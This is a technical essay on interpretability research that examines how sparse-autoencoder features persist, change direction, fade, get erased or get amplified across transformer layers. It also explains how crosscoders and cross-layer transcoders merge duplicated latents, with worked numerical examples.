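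A latent without a successor could still be in the stream if the next layer's SAE failed to represent it, in which case it should show up in that SAE's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues compared the error with the directions of the vanished latents and found no sign of them. They suggest that these features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged.

A feature that splits or merges hasn't disappeared, though. Suppose one latent at layer 2 fires on every use of "left", and the dictionary at layer 3 has one latent for the verb and another for the side. All the information is still in the stream, and the reconstruction may be perfect. But if the two uses are equally common, each new latent correlates with the old one at only about 0.7, so the count would include one disappearance and two appearances.

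The study also found pairs of latents that seemed to combine like logic gates. A layer 2 latent for Estonia resembled an AND of two layer 1 latents, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones, because it almost never fired without both. A layer 1 latent for "Life" resembled an OR of two layer 0 latents, one for organizations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life", because it almost always fired when either did. The overlap was at least 99.9% in both cases.

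The overlap is in one direction only. A true AND would fire whenever both of its inputs do, but the Estonian figure doesn't show this. A true OR would not fire when neither of its inputs does, and the figure for "Life" doesn't show that. A dictionary that merged two narrow latents into one broad latent would produce the same overlap as an OR that the network computes.

Other latents became more specialized with depth. One at layer 2 fired on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related latent at layer 4 fired mainly on evidence in court. In another pair, the layer 5 latent fired on "special" in several contexts, and the layer 7 latent fired on "Special" in the title of a law enforcement officer. Balcells and colleagues give examples of specialization and of gates but don't count either. They report shares only for latents that pass through, appear or disappear.

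Correlation between two latents does not show that one causes the other. When the researchers turned off an earlier latent, the later one changed more on average if the two had been strongly correlated, but the relationship was weak. They also note that turning off one of two redundant causes would have no visible effect.

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents by their weights alone. They used the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and searched for the one-to-one pairing of latents from two dictionaries that brought the paired weights as close together as possible. This gives every latent a partner, even if none fits, so they asked another language model to judge whether the published descriptions of the paired latents meant the same thing. When they started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the judged similarity declined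 gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute much of this to the dictionaries rather than to rapid change in the early network. The average number of active latents per token ranged from 59 to 141 across the first six dictionaries and from 69 to 83 across the next nineteen. When they chose dictionaries with more similar averages, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better.

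They also tried using the matches to skip a layer. They took the active latents at one layer, swapped each for its partner at the next, and decoded the result with the next layer's dictionary. From layer 10 on, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. Decoding the same latents with their own layer's dictionary, without any matching, worked about as well, so the experiment mainly shows that a single layer changes little of the stream at that depth.

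Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, asked where each latent of the same Gemma model comes from. For a latent in the stream after a layer, they found the latent with the closest direction in each of three other dictionaries, for the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. Then they ran text through the model and checked which candidates were active on the same token. If only the candidate in the earlier stream was active, the feature had probably persisted. If only the one in the MLP output was active, the MLP had probably created the feature. If both were active, the MLP had probably processed an existing feature. For some latents, no candidate was active.

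In layers 0 to 5, a large share of latents had either persisted or had no origin that the method could identify. The proportions were fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. After layer 18, fewer latents came from the MLP alone and more came from the earlier stream alone, so the last third of the network seems to form fewer new features. At layers 6, 12 and 18, Laptev and colleagues also removed the candidate sources from the stream to see whether the later latent switched off. Removing candidates in the earlier stream had the most effect, which is consistent with persistence but also with a layer amplifying the feature.

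These counts all mix changes in the network with differences between dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) shows that two SAEs can differ even when trained on identical activations. If 70% of a dictionary's latents have a counterpart in a second dictionary for the same layer, and 50% have one in the next layer's dictionary, the raw count suggests that half are lost between layers, but the loss is only about two sevenths of the latents that can be matched within a layer. Neither Balcells and colleagues nor Balagansky and colleagues measured this same-layer baseline, so their figures probably overstate how fast features appear and disappear.

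It would be better to match latents by their effects as well as their directions. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares dictionaries trained on the vision model DINOv2 from different random seeds. It recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output, alongside how many have similar directions. The share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper matches latents across seeds, but the same check would make sense for latents at different layers.

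### Same direction or same text?

Methods that train one dictionary for all layers, or match features between layers by their weights, identify a feature by its direction. Balcells and colleagues identify it by the text that activates it, as a crosscoder does. Lawson and colleagues also considered a design of this second type, an SAE that reads a token's concatenated vectors from all layers. They rejected it because a single set of activations for all layers cannot show at which layer a latent is active.

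To see how much this choice matters, imagine ten latents at layer 10 and what could happen to them by layer 11:

| Change from layer 10 to layer 11 | Latents | Same by direction? | Same by text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 5 | yes | yes |
| The direction turns, the text stays the same | 4 | no | yes |
| The direction stays, the text narrows | 1 | yes | no |

If we match latents by direction, six of the ten survive, and the two layers together contain 14 distinct features. If we match them by text, nine survive, and there are 11 distinct features. The gap grows with the distance between layers. For example, if each latent independently had the same chance of surviving each step, about 8% would survive five steps by direction and 59% by text.

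In real models, both the text that activates a feature and the feature's direction can change across layers. The text that activated a BERT direction for "left" narrowed to uses of the word as a verb, while Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder latents drifted in direction.

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same GPT-2 small dictionaries as Balcells and colleagues, but matched latents between layers by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, with a threshold of 0.3. At layer 0, 86.8% of latents had no match at layer 1. Only 16% of layer 1 latents lacked a match at layer 2, and in later layers 60% to 70% persisted from one layer to the next.

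The study that matched latents by direction found the largest loss between layers 0 and 1, while the one that matched them by the text they fire on found the heaviest losses in the late layers, where 80% of latents appear or disappear. The layer 0 dictionary is trained on the stream before any layer has added to it, so its latents can reflect only the token and its position. Cho and colleagues found that 91% of the latents that respond to a single vocabulary item are in this dictionary. The first layer then changes the vectors heavily, but a latent for "panic" can still fire on "panic", and its correlation with its successor at layer 1 was 0.97.

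The 12 dictionaries hold about 295,000 latents. If a latent counts as a new feature whenever it has no match at the previous layer, the match rates by direction imply roughly 127,000 distinct features. The comparison by text, with a loss of 50% to 80% at every step, implies between 160,000 and 240,000. These figures are rough, and the thresholds account for some of the difference. A cosine of 0.3, or an angle of about 73 degrees, is a loose test for "the same direction", whereas a correlation of 0.95 is strict. But the thresholds can't explain the first step, where few features survived even the loose test.

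Researchers disagree about whether comparing decoder directions can replace comparing activations on text. Balcells and colleagues tried decoder cosines early on and dropped them, partly because the organization of the stream might shift from layer to layer. Laptev and colleagues concluded that cosine similarity is a good proxy for correlated activity, because latents with different sets of active candidates also had clearly different cosine scores. This shows that the two measures are related, but it doesn't show that a high cosine picks out the same pairs as a correlation of 0.95.

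The choice of model may matter too. In Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues also found a sharp break after layer 0, with 82.8% of latents unmatched, but fewer than 5% were unmatched in the later layers. This fits Laptev and colleagues' finding that few new features form in those layers. The heavy losses in GPT-2 small's late layers could come from the model itself, its dictionaries or the strict text criterion.

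A much more extreme case is *Geneformer*, a network that learns from gene activity in single cells rather than from language. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compared decoder vectors and found that only 2% to 3% of the latents at any layer matched one at the next. Of the latents at layer 0, 98.2% lasted for three layers or fewer, and none survived past layer 11. The study concludes that the network rebuilds its biological content at every layer, but matching by direction cannot distinguish rebuilding a feature from rotating it.

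Whether a feature persists in the strict sense depends more on its direction than on the text that activates it. A neuron at layer 12 has fixed input weights, so it can read what layer 3 wrote only if the feature still lies along the direction those weights pick out. If the feature has moved completely to a new direction, some layer in between must have read it and written it again, which the description "written once" leaves out.

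Even so, a change in direction doesn't prove that the original feature is gone. Suppose layer 3 writes u, and layer 4 adds a perpendicular vector of the same length whenever u is present. A dictionary will find the sum of the two, which has a cosine of about 0.71 with u. A strict test of direction would count the sum as a new feature that replaced the old one, but u is still in the stream at full strength, and a neuron that reads u gets the same input as before.

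### Layers that erase earlier writing

A feature also disappears if a later layer cancels it. A neuron that reads u and writes −u in the same amount does this in one step.

The best-documented case is in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. Each attention layer has several heads that write to the stream in parallel. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) tracks the output of one head in layer 0. It uses a projection ratio to measure how much of that output remains in the stream. The ratio is 1 if the full output is still there and 0 if the stream contains nothing along its direction. After the attention part of layer 2, the ratio was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the opposite direction to the early head.

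To test whether the six heads were responding to the early head's output or writing something unrelated that happened to point the opposite way, the researchers stopped them from reading that output as content to pass on. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, and the heads' typical contribution along the vector fell to about zero. The researchers attribute about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 to the heads' dependence on this output. The ratio fell further after layer 2, so later components seem to erase some of the output too.

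The study's title refers to direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that credits each component with what its output would add directly to the final logits. If an early head writes a vector and later heads remove it, the shortcut credits the early head with an effect that barely reaches the output, and gives the later heads credit of the opposite sign. Both credits are misleading, because components in between may have used the vector before it was removed.

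One reason to erase a feature is to reduce interference between features in the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the hypothesis that some components perform "memory management" by removing stored information, and it calls the evidence from the four-layer model convincing. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features that the network later uses and then drops.

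Evidence that layers generally erase features is still limited. The four-layer case concerns one head in one small model, and a latent's disappearance from a dictionary does not prove that a layer removed anything. The projection ratio along the vanished latent's direction would help distinguish the possibilities. A ratio still near 1 would mean that the feature persists but the dictionary no longer captures it, while a drop to 0.12 would mean that the feature has mostly gone. Balcells and colleagues looked only at the part of the stream that the next dictionary failed to reconstruct, so their check cannot distinguish these two cases.

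Erasure depends on the earlier layer in the same way as amplification. The layer 2 heads write a negative amount along the direction of the early head's output when they can read that output, and almost nothing when they can't (w₀ = 0 in the notation used for amplification). A layer that can read a feature to cancel it could just as easily read it to add more.

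## Do later layers strengthen features that earlier layers wrote?

Later layers seem to strengthen some features. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues found latents for Copenhagen in successive layers, each helping to activate the next. It is less clear how often this happens, because most of the evidence comes from studies of whole layers.

An amplifying neuron reads a feature's direction u and writes more of it, which can also strengthen the feature relative to noise. Features in superposition interfere, so the strength along u may be 0.1 even when the feature is absent. If the neuron computes ReLU(s − 0.2), where s is the strength along u, it adds 0.8 to a real feature at strength 1 and nothing to the 0.1 of noise. The feature goes from 10 times as strong as the noise to 18 times as strong.

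### A growing stream makes old features fade

In most transformers, the norm (length) of the residual stream vector grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grows exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. The norm grows roughly exponentially over long stretches of layers in many other language models, although in some Pythia models it shrinks at certain depths. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B.

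This growth weakens old features even if no layer erases them, because each layer reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a fixed size. At 4.5% growth per layer, the stream is 1.55 times as long after ten layers, so a feature written once keeps about 64% of its original share, and about 21% after 36 layers.

To hold its share constant, the feature must also grow by 4.5% per layer. If it starts at strength 1, the first layer has to add 0.045 and the tenth has to add 0.067, which brings the strength to 1.55. By then, more than a third of that strength comes from layers that only amplified the feature.

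The amplifying layers also have to respond more strongly as depth increases. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the feature has strength 10. A layer that reads this 10% share has to write 0.45, while a layer ten layers later has to write 0.70 for the same share. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow at about the same rate as the stream. The MLPs in layers 30 to 43 also write vectors that get longer with depth when they receive random inputs of a fixed size.

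One proposed reason for the growth is that old information is easier to outweigh than to delete. To cancel a vector exactly, a layer must write its negative at the same length, but the layer's input is a rescaled copy that doesn't preserve that length. Writing newer features at a larger scale has much the same effect as shrinking the old ones.

Growth in the residual stream's norm doesn't show that layers amplify particular features, since adding new features also lengthens the stream. A layer output perpendicular to the stream must be about 30% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%, while an output pointing in the same direction needs to be only 4.5% as long. In GPT-2 XL, the layers' outputs are too short to explain the growth if they are perpendicular to the stream, so they must point partly along it. But this overlap could come from one large direction that almost every token shares,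 while most other features fade.

### The Copenhagen chain

Ameisen and colleagues compared two attribution graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which a model should complete with "Denmark". One graph used a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs) and the other used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each with 10 million latents in total. The PLT graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen latents at layer 1 replace this whole path.

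If seven MLPs each write something about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need a latent at each of the seven layers. A single cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent at layer 1 can account for all seven contributions, including any that a later MLP makes only in response to an earlier MLP's output.

To compare the two kinds of graph more generally, the researchers measured the average path length from the input tokens to the output. They took the absolute value of every connection and scaled each node's incoming connections to sum to 1. The influence of a path is the product of the scaled connections along it. If A is the matrix of these connections, A² gives the total influence of all two-step paths, A³ gives that of all three-step paths, and so on.

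Suppose a graph has the token "Copenhagen", a latent at layer 1, a latent at layer 2 and the output "Denmark". The layer 1 latent gets all its input from the token. The layer 2 latent gets 80% from the layer 1 latent and 20% from the token. The output gets 50% from the layer 2 latent, 30% from the layer 1 latent and 20% directly from the token. There are four paths:

| Path from token to output | Steps | Influence |
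|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 0.2 |
| Through layer 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Through layer 2 | 2 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Through layer 1, then layer 2 | 3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

The average path length, weighted by influence, is 2.2 steps. If a dictionary merges the two latents into one that gets all its input from the token, the direct path keeps its influence of 0.2 and the remaining 0.8 goes through a two-step path, so the average falls to 1.8.

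Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 steps for the PLTs and 2.3 for the CLT. They list these figures beside the two graphs for the Copenhagen prompt, but they also compared path lengths over a set of ordinary text prompts, and it's unclear whether the averages describe the two graphs or the larger set. The measure uses absolute values, so a latent that suppresses the output counts as much as one that supports it. It also leaves out influence that begins in a reconstruction error, because no path connects the error to a token.

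Even when the graph shows a long chain, most of the influence can skip some of its steps, because the residual stream carries what early layers write directly to every later layer. Suppose one latent creates a feature and six later latents amplify it, each adding half of the feature's current strength. Each amplifier then supplies a third of the feature's strength just after it (0.5/1.5). Weighted by influence, the average path goes through two of the six amplifiers, and the path through all six carries only about 0.1% of the influence.

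### What the collapsed graph loses

Merging the Copenhagen latents makes the graph easier to read, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that it also makes the path less vulnerable to missing latents. If a PLT has no latent for one link in the chain, what that layer writes appears as a reconstruction error, which has no inputs in the graph, so a researcher tracing the path backwards has to stop there. If each of seven latents had a 10% chance of being missing, independently of the others, the chain would be intact only 48% of the time. Paths that bypass the missing link would still connect some of the later latents to the earlier ones.

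But the collapsed graph can hide a real interaction. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen latents activate a Denmark latent, and latents for the city and the country then reinforce each other over successive layers. The CLT graph does not show this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model itself works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

The two accounts predict different results when someone intervenes on the model. Suppose that after layer 3 the Copenhagen feature has strength 1 and the Denmark feature has strength 0.5, and that each of the next two layers adds 10% of each feature's strength to the other. After layer 5, Copenhagen reaches 1.11. If a researcher deletes the Denmark feature after layer 3, Copenhagen reaches only 1.01. A CLT latent at layer 1 would have set its contributions to layers 4 and 5 before the deletion, so it would still bring Copenhagen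 to 1.11.

The PLT graph, too, describes a replacement model rather than the network itself. Its latents were also trained to imitate the MLPs, and a latent labelled "Copenhagen" might read some other direction that usually occurs with Copenhagen. The chain is good evidence that the MLPs at several layers write related information about the city. To show that each MLP does so because the previous one did, researchers would need to remove the feature from the original model's residual stream and check whether the later MLPs stop writing that information.

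### Refinement and shallow ensembles

The idea that layers gradually improve an existing representation is older than the study of single features. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, trace it to work on residual networks by Greff and colleagues in 2016 and Jastrzębski and colleagues in 2017. This hypothesis, called iterative inference, holds that each layer moves the current state slightly in a direction that reduces the network's prediction error. Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of many shallow networks whose outputs are added together.

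Amplification fits iterative inference, since a layer can reduce the error by strengthening a useful feature, but it can also do so by adding a new feature or removing an unhelpful one. The ensemble view is closer to cross-layer superposition, in which layers contribute to the same result without needing each other's output.

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. With two exceptions, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer made the predictions collapse, and swapping the last two layers in Pythia had a similar effect. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting, which the researchers took as evidence that some operations can run in either order.

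Robustness to swapping neighbouring layers is consistent with layers working in parallel, but also with amplification. If one layer strengthens a feature by 10% and the next by 20%, the feature ends up at 1.32 times its original strength in either order. Order matters when one layer creates the feature and the next amplifies it, because after a swap the amplifier would run before the feature exists. The robustness therefore suggests that neighbouring layers rarely depend on each other in this strict way.

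Lad and colleagues propose that transformers process text in four overlapping stages. Early layers combine tokens into words and names, and the next layers build features from the context. From about the middle of the network, groups of neurons promote particular next tokens, and the last layers suppress other tokens and adjust the model's confidence.

To study the third stage, Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would end in "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own predictions. Each neuron therefore carried part of the evidence, but this doesn't show whether the later neurons used the earlier ones' output. They also caution that averaging over many tokens may hide what happens for particular kinds of token.

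### Do late layers sharpen old features or build new ones?

Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems and calculated the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it was added to. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value that the layer erases it, and a value near zero that the layer writes something new. The values were mostly positive near the start, then largely negative for the rest of the first half of the network. Around the middle they switched to positive, and the outputs became much smaller relative to the stream.

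This is the most direct evidence that late layers strengthen what earlier layers wrote, but it concerns the stream as a whole. If a layer doubles a feature for French text and erases an equally strong feature for the word "panic", the two changes cancel and the cosine is zero, as if the layer had written something entirely new. Csordás and colleagues note the related problem that new features don't show up in the cosine if the layer also strengthens or erases old ones. They also warn that the interpretation of the cosine may not carry over fully to features in superposition.

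In another experiment, they skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of each later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model often changed later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though it affected the model's prediction about as much. They concluded that the late layers do important but mostly independent work to refine the prediction.

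However, late layers can amplify a feature even if they depend little on each other. Suppose a feature from the first half arrives at strength 1 and each of six late layers adds 10% to it. If we skip the first of these layers, the other five receive a feature about 9% weaker and each write about 9% less. This effect is small, even though all six layers amplify the feature and would add nothing if we removed the original. The experiment is better evidence against chains in which one late layer creates a feature and the next one depends on it completely. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so even a rare chain of this kind could have shown up, although ten problems is a small sample.

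They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. Csordás and colleagues infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. Lindsey and colleagues' argument for cross-layer superposition assumes spare layers of this sort. But spare layers would leave just as much room for amplification, and the maps can't distinguish amplification from cross-layer superposition.

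In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the cosine test on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. The switch from erasing to strengthening came at layers 26 to 32 of 48 in the 14-billion-parameter models and at layers 42 to 46 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter models. Larger models therefore have more late layers that mainly strengthen.

The exact position of the switch depends on how you define it. Hu and colleagues also measured where the prediction came close to its final form, using the logit lens, which converts the stream at an intermediate layer directly into next-token probabilities. The prediction usually reached that point after 80% of the layers, but for one small model on one task it did so at layer 1. They describe these measures as somewhat unstable.

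Some late layers weaken the leading answer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, gave models short family stories and asked how two people were related. Under the logit lens, words such as "aunt" and "grandson" had a very high probability about two-thirds of the way through each network, but in almost all the models that probability fell in the last few layers. For Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the longest stories reached as much as 50% at intermediate layers and then fell to 10% at the end, perhaps partly because the model is designed for a different prompt format.

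Later layers may replace early predictions instead of strengthening them. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with tokens that fit the context. The features behind the early and later predictions may therefore be different.

Late refinement also appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that in those with 150 million parameters or more, many late layers can be skipped with little effect on later computation.

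### How much does one layer depend on the last?

In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured how strongly neighbouring layers interact across the whole network, which the layer-skipping experiments do not show. In seven language models, they calculated a layer's output with and without the previous layer's contribution to its input, then divided the length of the difference by the length of the layer's normal output. This difference is w − w₀ in the notation used earlier, except that it covers the whole stream instead of one direction.

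The ratio is 0 if the two layers work in parallel and 1 if the later layer only amplifies what the previous one created. If both layers add 4.5% to a feature from a much earlier layer, the ratio is about 0.04.

For pairs of neighbouring layers, the average ratio rose from between 0.30 and 0.43 at the start of training, or at the earliest checkpoint available, to between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end. Neighbouring layers of a trained model therefore depend on each other much more than they would if they were only keeping old features from fading. Kim and Lim found that removing the dependent part of a layer's output harmed predictions more than removing a random vector of the same length, in every model and for every group of two to six layers.

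The ratio counts dependence between layers whether the later layer amplifies the previous one's feature, erases it or turns it into something else. Some of this dependence exists before training, since the Pythia models had ratios of 0.30 to 0.43 at initialization. The results can still be compatible with the independence that Csordás and colleagues found in late layers, because the strongest interactions in the smallest Pythia model became concentrated in a band of fairly early layers.

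In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) come closer to single features by following four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness, through Gemma 2 2B. They trained a linear classifier for each concept and scored how strongly the residual stream aligned with its direction at each layer. The truthfulness score rose most steeply at layer 14 and the toxicity score at layer 22. Amplification would raise the score, but so would several layers computing the concept jointly. The score also grows with the norm of the residual stream, so it can rise even if the concept's share stays the same.

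Palit and colleagues also used a CLT to trace which latents contribute to these scores. They found a shared core of latents that become active early and stay active through the network. A CLT could produce the same result for a feature that many later layers amplify, as it did for Copenhagen, so this finding doesn't distinguish persistence from amplification.

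## How does a dictionary shared across layers remove the copies, and how much does it save?

The chain of Copenhagen latents collapsed because a latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can write to many layers, so one latent can cover what several MLPs add about the same city. A crosscoder does much the same for the residual stream, and its equations differ slightly from those of a sparse autoencoder.

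### One activation and many decoder vectors

Let x(l) be a token's residual stream vector after layer l. A crosscoder computes a single activation for each latent i, adding up evidence from all the layers:

fᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ wᵢ(l) · x(l) + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds every layer from the same activations, using a separate decoder vector dᵢ(l) for each latent at each layer:

x̂(l) = c(l) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(l)

Training minimizes the error summed over layers, plus a penalty:

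Σₗ ‖x(l) − x̂(l)‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖dᵢ(l)‖

With one layer, this is the SAE loss. With several, a latent's decoder vectors set the feature's strength and direction at each layer, so one latent can follow a feature whose direction changes. However, the ratio of the feature's strengths at different layers is the same on every token. If a latent's decoder vectors have length 1 at layer 5 and length 2 at layer 6, the reconstruction always doubles the feature between those layers. A feature that doubles on some tokens and stays the same on others needs a second latent, or the reconstruction will have an error.

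Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical circuit in which the MLPs of layers L+2 and L+3 combine features 1 and 2 into feature 3. Separate SAEs for layers L to L+4 need 13 latents, connected by 14 arrows. Ten of the arrows show a feature causing itself at the next layer, and the other four show features 1 and 2 feeding feature 3. An ideal crosscoder represents each feature once, so it needs only three latents and two arrows. If each MLP supplies half of feature 3, the feature's decoder vector has length 0 at the first two layers, ½ at L+2 and 1 at L+3 and L+4.

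Merging leaves the penalty unchanged here. With all three features on at strength 1, features 1 and 2 each add 5λ and feature 3 adds 2.5λ, for a total of 12.5λ with either 13 separate latents or three shared ones. The crosscoder benefits by having ten latents left for other features. Lindsey and colleagues chose this penalty partly so they could compare the crosscoder's loss directly with that of ordinary SAEs.

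Lindsey and colleagues also describe an alternative penalty that joins all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and uses its length, √(Σₗ ‖dᵢ(l)‖²), as the CLT penalty also does. In the example, this would reduce the penalty on the shared latents from 12.5λ to about 6.0λ, so this version rewards merging directly. They say it gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents in the whole model, but they prefer the plain sum of decoder lengths when finding features specific to one layer matters.

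The crosscoders defined in *fmxcoders* (2026) keep a set number of the strongest latents and train on reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty. A shared latent counts once toward that number however many layers it covers, so the three features would count as three.

### Which layers may a latent read?

The basic crosscoder is called acausal because its latents read every layer, including layers later than the one they help to rebuild. Its latent for feature 3 could take most of its evidence from layer L+4 and use it to reconstruct layer L+2. That is acceptable for describing activations. It is awkward for tracing a circuit, because the latent's contribution at an early layer then depends on something the network has not computed yet. Several variants restrict what a latent reads or writes:

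| Design | Each latent reads | Each latent helps rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal crosscoder | the stream at every layer | the stream at every layer |
| Locally masked crosscoder | the stream at K neighbouring layers | the stream at the same K layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | the stream at one layer | the stream at that layer and all later ones |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the stream before one MLP | the outputs of that MLP and all later ones |
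| Pre/post-MLP crosscoder | the stream before one MLP | that stream and the MLP's output |

When each latent reads from a single layer, a researcher can trace causes without following a chain of copies. Suppose latent j reads at layer 1 and writes to every later layer, and latent i reads at layer 10. If most of i's input comes from what j writes at layer 10, the researcher can trace that input directly to latent j, which is computed at layer 1. With separate SAEs, the researcher would have to trace it through up to nine links between copies of one feature.

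For the cross-layer transcoder, let x(k) be the stream that the MLP of layer k reads, and let y(l) be the output of the MLP of layer l. Each latent belongs to one layer and has one encoder vector:

aᵢ(k) = JumpReLU(wᵢ(k) · x(k))

JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold that the latent learns in training, and otherwise outputs zero. The prediction for the MLP at layer l adds up contributions from the latents of that layer and all earlier layers:

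ŷ(l) = Σₖ≤ₗ Σᵢ aᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→l)

Here dᵢ(k→l) is what latent i of layer k writes at layer l. Training minimizes the squared error of all the MLP outputs together, plus a sparsity penalty. If we keep only the terms with k = l, each layer has its own per-layer transcoder (PLT).

In the example, a shared dictionary saves fewer latents when it predicts MLP outputs instead of the stream. Features 1 and 2 were already present at layer L, and no MLP writes them again, so they appear in none of the MLP outputs. Feature 3 appears in two outputs, so PLTs would need two latents for it, one at L+2 and one at L+3, while a CLT would need one. Sharing therefore reduces the count from 2 latents to 1, compared with 13 to 3 for the stream.

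A CLT has no advantage over PLTs for a feature that one layer writes and later layers leave unchanged. If a CLT does better than PLTs with the same number of latents, several MLPs must be writing outputs that one early activation can predict. This can happen when MLPs amplify a feature, compute it jointly, or read it and write it in a new direction.

### One dictionary for 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues compared one acausal crosscoder with a separate SAE for each layer of an 18-layer model. They scaled each layer's activations so that every layer counted about equally, and used the same penalty coefficient throughout. For each compute budget, they searched for the best combination of training length and dictionary size.

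Each crosscoder latent has 18 encoder vectors and 18 decoder vectors, so a crosscoder with F latents takes as much computation per training step as 18 SAEs with F latents each, or 18F latents in total. The crosscoder had a lower loss than the SAEs when the total number of latents was equal, but a higher loss when the amount of computation was equal. At large amounts of computation, it needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

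These results imply that one shared latent replaces roughly nine separate ones. If a crosscoder with F latents takes twice as much computation to train as the SAEs that match it, and both train for equally long, those SAEs have about 9F latents between them. The two methods would need equal computation if each shared latent replaced 18, which would require every feature to be present at every layer. The estimate is crude because the researchers tuned training length separately for each method, but it suggests that the typical saving in latents is large, though well below the 18-fold maximum.

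This loss understates the benefit for anyone studying the whole model. Its penalty adds up decoder norms over layers, so it measures how sparsely the dictionary describes each layer, and a latent present at 18 layers counts 18 times. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also compared reconstruction error with the total number of latents active on a token, summed over all the SAEs. They call the crosscoder's benefit by that measure "dramatic". After training, someone could in principle get the same result by grouping the SAE latents that fire on the same text, but they expect this to be hard in practice because SAE training is partly random and the latents at neighbouring layers may not match.

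Another experiment tested whether a crosscoder needs to cover the whole network. In a locally masked crosscoder, each latent reads and writes only a window of K neighbouring layers, which reduces the compute needed. The loss fell fairly steadily as K went from 1, which is the same as separate SAEs, to the full depth of the model. If most features lasted about three layers, the loss should have fallen quickly up to K = 3 and then flattened. A masked crosscoder also did about as well as a smaller global one that used the same compute. These results fit a wide range of feature lifetimes, from a few layers to nearly the whole network.

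The weakly causal crosscoder was slightly more computationally efficient than the global crosscoder and slightly less efficient than the SAEs. It needed three to four times as many latents as the global crosscoder for the same performance, probably in part because a feature can enter the stream at different depths on different tokens. A weakly causal crosscoder then needs a separate latent for each depth, while a global crosscoder can use one latent for all of them because it reads every layer. Some copies may therefore remain in any design that ties a latent to one reading layer, including a CLT.

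The computation figures for the causal design assume a simple implementation that also multiplies the decoder vectors of inactive latents. Skipping those multiplications would help causal crosscoders most, since they have many more decoder vectors than encoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues thought this might even let causal crosscoders reach the same loss as SAEs with less computation.

### Norms that fade and directions that drift

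The decoder vectors of a shared latent show how its feature changes with depth. Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 randomly chosen latents across the layers. Most peaked at one layer and declined on either side. The decline was sudden for some latents, as it would be for a feature confined to a few layers. More often it was gradual, and many latents had a substantial norm at most or all layers. The latents that peaked at a given layer looked similar to those of an SAE trained on that layer and were about as easy to interpret, though the researchers call this an anecdotal impression.

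They then compared the directions of each latent's decoder vectors across layers. One example latent changed direction over about the same number of layers as its norm took to fade, another kept a stable direction for as long as it was strong, and a third stayed strong through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. In a random sample of 36 latents, directions were much more stable than chance but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the norm was high. Decoder vectors can be much more stable than chance and still point in quite different directions, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. For example, a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance, but the vectors would be more than 70 degrees apart.

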